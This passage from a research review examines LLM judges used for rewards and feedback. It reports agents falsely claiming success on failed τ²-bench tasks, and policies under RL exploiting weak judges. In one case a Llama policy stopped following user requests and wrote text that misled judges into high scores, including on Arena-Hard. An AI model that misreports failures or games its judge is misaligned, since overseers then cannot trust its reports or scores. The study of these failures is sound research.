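The τ²-bench transcripts did contain useful evidence. Advani trained a simple word-frequency classifier on known outcomes, and it reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company could review only 10% of its conversations, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. But the classifier's AUC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. A policy trained with the classifier as its reward could probably learn to avoid the words that the classifier associates with false successes.

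### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often check a judge by comparing its scores with people's ratings, but this is a poor check if the people can't tell whether the agent succeeded either. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 τ²-bench conversations for satisfaction and four related qualities, such as clarity and helpfulness, without knowing the outcomes.

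They were satisfied with 40 of the 150 conversations, but the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%), almost the same as the overall failure rate of 57.3%. As a predictor of task success, satisfaction had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, and none of the other four qualities predicted success either. Forty conversations are a small sample, but the researchers found a similar problem in a set of maths tutoring sessions. Of the 31 sessions that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 had ended in a wrong answer.

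Two judges from different companies gave scores that correlated above 0.8 with the satisfaction ratings. These judges were excellent by the usual standard of agreement with people, but the ratings they matched had no value as a measure of success.

The same researchers also found that a judge could do better with the right information and instructions. They ran 14 models at two temperature settings, which gave 25 usable agents and about 3,700 conversations. A judge that played a shopper and saw neither the agent's tool calls nor the customer's task had an AUC of 0.49. Another judge, which saw both and was told to put policy and task completion first, had an AUC of 0.73. Of the conversations this second judge accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% overall.

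This judge's average scores put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for agents further apart. Averaging the scores of four judges did not reduce this 31% error rate, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. The ranking also does not test whether the judge can compare attempts by a single policy, which GRPO requires.

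Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it receives, not on how capable it is. Evidence clearly helped here, but Im's results suggest that capability matters too. With the same transcripts and no policy, GPT-5.6 Sol had a J of 0.46 and GPT-4.1 mini only 0.09.

### Where verdicts and outcomes agree

Some judges agree well with people on whether work meets its requirements. *ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday jobs, such as writing a note or editing a file, and breaks each requirement into short statements that are either true or false. On 278 statements where human annotators had reached a consensus, the judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. It passed 12 of the 76 statements the annotators had failed and failed 16 of the 202 they had passed. The researchers did not compare verdicts on whole tasks, where one mistaken pass on an essential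 requirement could make a failed task count as a success.

*ParaAgent*'s judge looks similarly good, agreeing with human labels 81% to 89% of the time, but a sample of 100 trajectories is too small to establish that its false-positive rate is low. Even if 50 of the trajectories were failures, a measured rate of 20% would be consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 33%.

False positives could be harmful in that system. It also rewards the agent for a well-organized plan only when the reward for the final answer is positive, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts can earn the plan reward too. Another part of the reward limits the harm because it depends on whether the agent found and successfully used the right tools, which a program can check.

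The next table gives the error rates that can be calculated from these studies. The studies differ in method as well as task. For example, Bodhwani and colleagues used the benchmark's outcomes as ground truth, while *ShellBench* chose its sample partly by the judge's verdicts, which can distort both error rates.

| Task and ground truth | Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
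| Phone tasks, human labels (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | 94% | 9% | 0.85 |
| Single requirements, human labels (*ShellBench*) | The benchmark's own judge | 92% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Customer service, human labels (Im) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Customer service, benchmark outcome (Bodhwani and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Customer service, benchmark outcome (Im) | GPT-4.1 mini | 98.5% | 92.3% | 0.06 |

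Judges seem to agree with people most when the result is visible and the question is narrow, such as whether a setting on a phone has changed. Customer service is harder to judge because a conversation can go smoothly while the agent breaks a rule or records the wrong thing. Even with a rubric fitted to known outcomes, a small judge scored near chance on the older τ-bench. In all these tasks, judges have the most trouble with failures that look like finished work, including unmet conditions, partly completed requests and actions the agent should have refused.

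Agents differ in how often they claim success after failing. Advani found that, among failed τ²-bench attempts, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The same judge would probably have a much lower false-positive rate on GPT-5.2's attempts than on Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A developer who tested the judge on an agent that usually admits failure could therefore measure a low rate, then see it rise if training taught the policy to claim success more often.

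## Whether written feedback makes the next attempt more correct

Besides training on judges' verdicts, developers paste judges' critiques into the prompt for another attempt, fine-tune models on them, or store them as lessons for later tasks. All three uses rely on the judge to explain failures usefully, but judges often don't notice that an attempt has failed.

### Separating feedback from a second try

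An improved second attempt is weak evidence that the feedback helped, because models often do better when they try again without any. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, then 55 after revising its work using a judge's feedback. If the same agent solves 52 when told only to revise, the feedback accounts for three of the 15 additional tasks solved, and the extra attempt accounts for the rest.

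Revision can also spoil correct work, so an experiment has to count both kinds of change:

net change = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers fixed − accuracy × share of right answers broken

If an agent is 80% accurate, and feedback fixes 30% of its wrong answers but breaks 10% of its right ones, its accuracy changes by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02, a drop of two percentage points. An agent that starts out more accurate has more right answers that feedback can break.

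The revised answers need checking against ground truth, because a second LLM judge may make the same mistakes as the first and count wrong revisions as improvements. Having people grade the critiques also helps, since a weak agent can fail to use good advice and a strong one can succeed despite bad advice.

### The early results

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models asked to review their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. One explanation is that a model able to spot its mistake could have avoided it. A separate judge might do better, since it may have knowledge that the first model lacks.

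Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested separate judges with a benchmark called JETTS, which covers maths, programming and instruction-following. A model answered a question and revised its answer nine times, using a judge's critique each time. The judge then picked the best of the ten versions. The researchers compared the result with two simpler methods. In one, the same judge picked the best of ten answers written without feedback. In the other, the model gave a single answer, choosing the likeliest next word at each step. The score was the lower of two ratios:

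score = min(accuracy with critiques ÷ accuracy of the judge's pick, accuracy with critiques ÷ accuracy of the single answer)

A score above 1 would mean that revision beat both methods. All six judges tested this way scored below 1, from 0.941 to 0.996, so none showed a benefit. Taking the lower ratio pulls the score down slightly even when critiques make no difference, so 0.996 is close to no effect. SFR-Judge 70B, one of the best judges at picking finished answers, scored only 0.951 for its critiques.

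Those judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and methods have changed too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, reports that unaided self-correction can still fail or make answers worse, but that revision works better when something reliably identifies the error. Many systems now give the model outside evidence, such as search results or error messages from running its code. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves over several turns. Recent experiments have added a comparison with plain retries, which much of the earlier work lacked.

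### What a teacher adds to a plain retry

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) paired thirteen open models as students and teachers. The student attempted a problem, and a program checked the answer. If the answer was wrong, the teacher wrote feedback without revealing the solution, and the student tried again, up to ten attempts in total. In one comparison the student retried with no feedback, and in another it wrote its own.

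The tasks were olympiad maths (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about unfamiliar languages (Linguini) and visual puzzles on grids (ARC-AGI1). The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| Source of feedback | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain retry) | 43.9 (+20.7) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 18.2 (+11.6) |
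| The student itself | 48.6 (+24.7) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 26.9 (+17.1) |
| Best teacher for each student | 60.5 (+36.9) | 68.7 (+35.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retrying without feedback produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher. Without this comparison, the whole gain would have been attributed to feedback. The student's own feedback added 4 to 6 points to the gain on three of the tasks. On Linguini it changed the gain by about a point, but the paper's table and text give opposite directions for the change.

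The best teachers added 10 to 17 points to the gain from retrying. Those figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best teacher for each student from as many as thirteen, and some of those teachers probably scored highest by luck. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI1, the teachers also received details of how the answer had failed, such as the first failing test. On Omni-MATH, the teachers were told only that the answer was wrong and still added 16 points, which is stronger evidence that the feedback itself helped.

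A model's skill at solving problems was a poor guide to its skill at teaching. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers for the same student, the weaker solver was the better teacher in 29% to 41% of cases. Differences between students explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, compared with at most about 12% for differences between teachers. The students ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, so it is unsurprising that they differed widely in their ability to use advice.

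In a smaller experiment with four Gemma models, the researchers gave some teachers the correct answer. The share of Linguini puzzles solved rose from 19.5% to 46.3%, but on ARC-AGI1 it rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%, and the benefit on maths was also modest. Having the answer seems to help most when the teacher can't otherwise work out what went wrong.

This design made feedback safer than it would be in a task with no checkable outcome. The program ended each episode as soon as the student answered correctly, so bad advice could never lead the student to change a correct answer. The teacher also never had to decide whether the student had made an error.

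### Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied judges that do have to make that decision. They used seven public benchmarks, covering tasks from translation and news summaries to arithmetic. On each, they varied whether the judge received the material the answer had to be faithful to, such as a source article or the user's instructions. They call a judge with this material "informed" and one without it "blind".

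In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but it replied that the passages did not establish the cost. A blind judge, which did not see the passages, found nothing wrong in three runs. The reply declined to guess, which is sensible when information is missing. The same judge found the error when it was given the passages.

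A more capable judge didn't make up for not having the source document. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The three judges had a J of 0.13 to 0.17 without the document and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, but Opus without the document was far less accurate than Gemini with it.

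The researchers then tested whether a judge's comments improved the next answer. On three of the benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on each answer, and the model that wrote the answer revised it. The researchers scored the revisions without an LLM judge. The blind judge saw only the response on the instruction-following task and only the worked solution on the maths task. On the question-answering task, it saw the question but not the supporting passage.

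| After one revision | Instructions met (IFEval) | Questions right (HaluEval) | Maths problems right (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's comments | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's comments | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Told exactly what a program found wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's comments did much more harm than a plain retry. The answers had to meet 1,664 requirements in total, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and initially met about 1,400 of them. Revising after those comments fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the answers had met. A plain retry fixed 98 and broke 56, about a sixth as many.

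In 185 of the 331 cases where a revision broke a requirement that the answer had already met, the judge's feedback had criticized the answer on that requirement. In the other 146, the feedback hadn't mentioned the requirement, which broke as a side effect of edits aimed at something else. Even accurate feedback can therefore lead to new errors if the agent rewrites more than it needs to.

Repeating the blind feedback increased the damage. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the informed judge, it rose to about 92.6%, compared with 89.9% for plain retries. Acting only on the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the first-round loss by about 60%.

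Hiding the whole task severely handicaps a judge, and few real systems would do it. In a more realistic follow-up, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if the developer had put those in separate instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. The question-answering result is less clear, because scores fell by 3.7 points after the blind judge's comments and by 3.0 points after a plain retry.

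The maths result shows that a plain retry, used as the comparison, can itself lower accuracy. When told only to revise, the model broke 69 of its 265 correct solutions and fixed about 11 wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction and check its answer against it, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. The request to revise may push it to change a correct answer. A judge's comments can therefore beat a plain retry and still do worse than leaving the answer alone, as comments from both Gemini judges did on this task.

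On the maths task too, the informed Gemini judge had the right material, but only about one in five of its complaints was correct, and revision broke 29 solutions while fixing 23. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini, the informed judge improved the results on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, and the blind judge lowered all three. The choice of judge mattered much more when the judge had something to check the answer against.

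The theory behind the study is less well supported than its main comparisons. The researchers made 83 testable predictions based on a theory of how control systems work and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set in advance. The revising models were also small. Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the question-answering and maths solutions, and a stronger agent might be better at ignoring a false complaint.

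### Why more context sometimes makes no difference

These results can be reconciled with Advani's finding that judges were no better at spotting false claims of success when they had the full task specification. A judge needs the relevant evidence and also has to use it.

If a right answer and a wrong answer would look identical in the judge's prompt, the judge will accept both equally often, however capable it is. For example, the reply about building costs would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. Adding the passages to the prompt lets the judge tell the two situations apart, but doesn't ensure that it will.

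Advani's judges failed to use useful evidence already in the transcripts, and giving them the specification added more to read without fixing that problem.

Kumar and colleagues' own data include similar failures. When a judge of long-document summaries received the documents, its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700 (guessing gives 0.5). On dialogues, it rose from 0.614 to 0.639. The judge apparently couldn't make much use of the evidence in prompts that long.

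Selecting the evidence the judge sees can help. In a test on 166 answers, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as with the full text, but made slightly more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss in the errors found. In a separate test, false complaints rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no document to 20.9 with an unrelated one.

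Even a correct reference answer can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 with no source and 0.769 with the article. Adding a good human-written summary to the article lowered it to 0.618. The judge started marking accurate sentences as errors, probably because the human summary didn't include the same facts. On questions with a single right answer, a reference improved the judge's accuracy.

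### How often the critiques are right

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of human checks on judges' critiques. The judges reviewed agents working on τ-bench shopping requests and on data-analysis programs. For each step, the judge wrote a critique and then decided whether the step contained an error. Three experienced data scientists graded 1,131 critiques of steps the judges had flagged.

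| Judge | Critiques graded | Right step, sound explanation | Right step, poor explanation | No error to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

About half the critiques were right about both the step and the reason. A critique that identified the right step but gave the wrong reason would be harmless if a developer used only the verdict, but it could mislead an agent that follows the explanation. In the paper's summary, the strongest judge has about 88% agreement on the step and 65% on the reasoning, higher than the 84% and 58% calculated from the combined counts for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort.

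More reasoning improved the critiques considerably. At low effort, GPT-OSS-120B flagged a sound step in about two of every five critiques. Qwen3's critiques were slightly more reliable than those of GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, but it wrote far fewer of them and found fewer real errors. The annotators didn't look for errors that every judge had missed, so the grades don't measure how many there were. The annotators saw the whole trajectory, including later steps that were hidden from the judges.

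Pisupati and colleagues also used a judge while an agent was running. The agent, GPT-5-mini, attempted 115 shopping tasks ten times per setting. The judge reviewed each step and could trigger one retry, with its critique attached. Some versions of the judge's prompt included twenty earlier critiques as examples. The only statistically significant improvement came when annotators had approved all twenty. The effects were small, and the researchers did not compare retries with a critique to retries without one.

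A program can grade a model's advice in simulated worlds where the best action is known. Li and Zhong (2025), in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, asked models to name the best next action. DeepSeek-R1 was right 99% of the time in a grid puzzle about unlocking a door, 83% in a text simulation of household chores, 78% in a crafting game and 0% for a robot arm. These models are now old, but the spread shows that useful feedback in one setting is weak evidence of useful feedback in another.

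### Training on critiques

The strongest evidence in favor of critiques comes from using them as training data. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested whether explanations teach an agent more than corrected actions do. Their method works in four steps:

1. A student model attempts a set of tasks.
2. An expert model reviews every action. For each mistake, it writes a critique and a corrected action.
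3. The researchers leave the mistake in the record and train the student to write the critique, followed by the corrected action.
4. The trained student then works alone, with no critic.

The expert, Gemma 4 31B, had access to information hidden from the students, such as the correct actions and the grading criteria. The researchers trained four students on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and on WebShop, a simulated online store. Students trained on critiques and corrections beat students trained on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of student and benchmark, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. One gain of 27 points raised that average considerably, and the median gain was about 6 points.

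Another comparison isolates the effect of the explanations more clearly. Students that learned to write only the critique did better in all eight cases, by an average of 5 points, than students that saw the same mistake and learned only the correction. Students can apparently learn something from an explanation that they don't learn from an example of the right action.

The quality of these critiques depended heavily on the expert's extra information. The table shows the three smaller students' success rates on the τ²-bench tasks. The corrected actions in the third column came from the expert with the extra information.

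| Student | Before training | Corrected actions only | Critiques and corrections, informed expert | Critiques and corrections, uninformed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 52.1% | 44.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 60.3% | 57.7% |

Taking the information away from the expert lowered success by 7.5 points on average. Two of the three students then did worse than students trained only on an informed expert's corrections. All three still improved on their starting scores by 2 to 10 points, so critiques from an expert without the answer were of some use. Zeng and colleagues didn't test how much of that improvement came from the critiques and how much from the corrections.

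Gemma 4 31B also improved when it was its own expert, by 4.3 points on τ²-bench and 7.9 on WebShop. This is consistent with the earlier failures of self-correction, because the model had access to information as the expert that it lacked as the student. The same model also played the customers on τ²-bench and judged part of the outcome, which may have favored students that had learned from it. Students also improved on WebShop, which checks purchases against the requested product and its features.

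Critique training also gave one student, Nemotron, a better start for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps of GRPO, its success on held-out tasks was about 5 points higher when it started from the critique-trained model than when it started from the untrained model. The run from the critique-trained model matched the other run's best result after about 60 steps. The researchers did not repeat this case study with other students.

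### Keeping critiques as lessons

An agent can also keep written feedback for later tasks without any training. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted each task eight times. A judge diagnosed the failures and any successes that seemed to happen for the wrong reasons. The system compared the attempts, turned the diagnoses into general lessons, and gave the agent relevant lessons on later tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the success rate on WebArena's copies of real websites from 64.2% to 72.9%.

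Replacing the judge with the benchmark's own success and failure labels lowered success rates on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. On WebArena, the judge already had the official result and the reference answer, so the comparison measures how much its diagnoses added to that information. It doesn't show that a judge without the answer would do better than the labels.

Part of the benefit came from catching lucky successes. The correct answer to some WebArena tasks is "N/A" because the requested item doesn't exist. An agent that gives up early and returns nothing can pass such a task, and with only a success label, that attempt would become an example to follow. The judge flagged 412 of 7,937 officially successful attempts as lucky, and 345 of those contained no final answer. People checked a sample of attempts and agreed with 86 of the judge's 94 flags in it. The largest drop, 8.5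 points, was on the map website, which had the most cases of this kind.

Song and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent should have to beat plain retries. On four of the websites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts, but it solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. With Hippo's lessons, its single-attempt success rate on the same sites averaged 71.8%. Retrying only helps if a checker can pick out the successful attempt, whereas the lessons raise the success rate of each attempt. But producing the lessons also took eight attempts per task.

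On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the judge saw only the problem, the agent's actions and the proposed fix, not the official results. Success still rose from 81.5% to 88.5%, which is this study's best evidence that critiques can help when the judge cannot see those results. Song and colleagues did not test this setting without the judge's diagnoses, so the rise also includes the effect of comparing eight attempts and sorting the lessons.

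The sorting mattered over longer periods. In a sequence of programming tasks, two other memory systems helped at first, but as their stored lessons accumulated, they did worse than an agent with no memory. After 400 tasks, Hippo solved 82% of a fixed set of unseen tasks, while a version that kept adding lessons without revising or deleting old ones solved 66%.

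## Whether a stronger judge prevents the exploitation

Many of the judges that accepted wrong answers in these experiments were small or old, so the problem may fade as judges improve. Better models should make safer judges if policies are exploiting the judge's own mistakes. But if exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, progress may not help, because policies improve too.

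Zhou's self-play experiments can't separate the two explanations, because a stronger judge always came with an equally strong policy.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang, whose experiment supplied the example about Randy's pictures, trained the same policies against different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out school maths problems before GRPO. The eight judges that supplied the rewards came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each. The judges answered yes or no without seeing the correct answer or writing out their reasoning first.

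The judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang logged acceptance rates. No pairing's average accuracy on the held-out problems rose by more than four percentage points at any stage. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while that policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

Most of the accepted wrong answers were ordinary, fluent solutions. An AI agent sorted 220 of them by their first error. It found 127 with a wrong plan (such as a missing step), 54 with an arithmetic slip, and 28 with a misread quantity.

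Wang then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. The smaller policy's lack of progress under the judges is therefore no evidence against them, because even a perfect reward didn't produce a detectable gain.

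The larger policy did have room to improve, but training on the judges' rewards didn't clearly improve it. Even this contrast is weak evidence. With 200 test problems, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so a small gain under a judge could have gone unnoticed.

### Why training samples suggested more progress

Accuracy on the policies' own training samples rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the larger policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it rose from 51% to 74%. In the four pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise came from sharper sampling.

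During training, the policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so its answers to the same problem vary. In the held-out test, it always chose the most likely next word and gave one answer per problem. Suppose its most likely answer to a problem is correct but appears in only half of its samples. If training raises that share to 80%, accuracy on samples rises by 30 percentage points, even though the policy could already solve the problem.

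Wang found that after 50 training steps with the same pairing, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points for random samples but by only 3.5 points for the most likely answers, which is within the margin of error. Training on the answer key produced the same pattern at that stage, so sharpening isn't a sign that a policy is exploiting its judge. But a developer who checked only training samples against a key could mistake sharpening for new skill.

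### The judge's skill or its lead

To measure how deeply each policy exploited its judge, Wang compared the judge's false-positive rate before training with its rate in steps 101 to 150:

depth = (later FPR − initial FPR) ÷ (1 − initial FPR)

A depth of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and a depth of 1 means it accepts all of them. Wang set the acceptance threshold for each pairing so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. With the smaller policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.16 to 0.47. That is a rise of 0.31 out of a possible 0.84, so the depth was about 0.37.

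| Judge | Policy | Initial AUC | FPR, initial → later | Depth | Policy's accuracy, initial → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
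| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

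Judges with a higher initial AUC tended to be exploited less. The rank correlation between initial AUC and exploitation depth was −0.69, where −1 would mean that a higher AUC always went with shallower exploitation. The uncertainty range is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge was also exploited less, but size did not predict depth well across families. Against the same small policy, the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

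The best judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, seems to have prevented harm without producing a measurable benefit. Accuracy stayed level when it was the judge, but fell sharply under several weaker judges. Even so, the Qwen judge came to accept about half of the wrong answers it was given.

Wang also calculated each judge's lead over its policy, using the policy's accuracy before training:

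lead = ln(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

In two comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was exploited sooner. If a lead protects a judge, that judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.4 over the smaller policy, and exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of only 1.5 over the larger policy, but exploitation took about 90 steps to reach the same depth. In the other comparison, which Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead was exploited after about 19 steps, compared with 37 for the other judge. Both times, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer.

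However, these 12 pairings can't settle the matter. For any one policy, the lead is the judge's AUC, converted to a different scale, minus a constant, so only comparisons between the two policies can separate the effect of skill from that of the lead. Depth correlated less strongly with the lead (−0.30) than with AUC (−0.69), but the uncertainty range for the difference just reaches zero. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they are not 12 independent tests.

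Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many of the problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). It also came from a different generation of Qwen models. A judge much weaker than its policy might fail in ways that this experiment couldn't reveal.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that immediately answers yes or no is easy to improve on. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether reasoning before scoring makes a judge harder to exploit. Their tasks were general user instructions with no answer key, so they treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges learned only to predict the gold-standard judge's score, while others learned to reproduce its written reasoning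 first.

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the fall. Nor did adding a KL penalty or giving the largest judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each task.

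When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from the gold judge rose throughout training, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled the judge into giving a useless response a high score.

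The same tactic worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder prompts, it beat the baseline 39% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to include warnings about the tactic, but this didn't prevent the exploitation. The two policies built on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the outcome may depend on the starting model.

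The gold judge's high scores are therefore poor evidence that reasoning judges produce better policies. The scores may be high because the smaller judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so text that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. This would fit another experiment, in which reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's written reasoning produced policies that fooled only the training judge.

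Longer reasoning by the judges also led to policies that the gold judge rated more highly. The judges' reasoning averaged about 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring, and the longest led to the highest ratings. Without ground truth, nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from better work and how much from better deception. A developer who used a stronger judge as the final check before release could therefore approve a policy that scored well partly by deceiving that judge.

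### Stronger judges with detailed rubrics

A stronger judge helped much more in experiments at Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. In each run, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b judged every response against a rubric written for that question.

To detect exploitation, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had started marking as satisfied by the policy in the previous 25 steps, and measured the share that three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward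 trend.

The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker one, but about a seventh as many. Both gave credit when a response met part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely discussed the right topic. After step 200, the policy trained with the weaker judge lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

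Here gpt-oss-120b held up, even though it was the gold judge that Liu and colleagues' policy deceived. Checking one criterion at a time leaves less room for persuasion than giving an overall score, which may explain the difference. The training may also have been too short for such tactics to emerge, since the medical results run to about step 450 and the deceptive policy improved fastest after step 700. However, the two experiments used different training settings, so their step counts aren't strictly comparable.

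Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. When given the rubric, the three frontier models preferred the medical policy trained on the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

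About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore score higher by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false. The stronger judge cut the loss of overall quality by roughly half on medical questions and by more on science questions, but it couldn't penalise faults the rubric didn't mention.

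The three frontier models are a stronger reference than either training judge, but they aren't ground truth and may miss the same errors as the training judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

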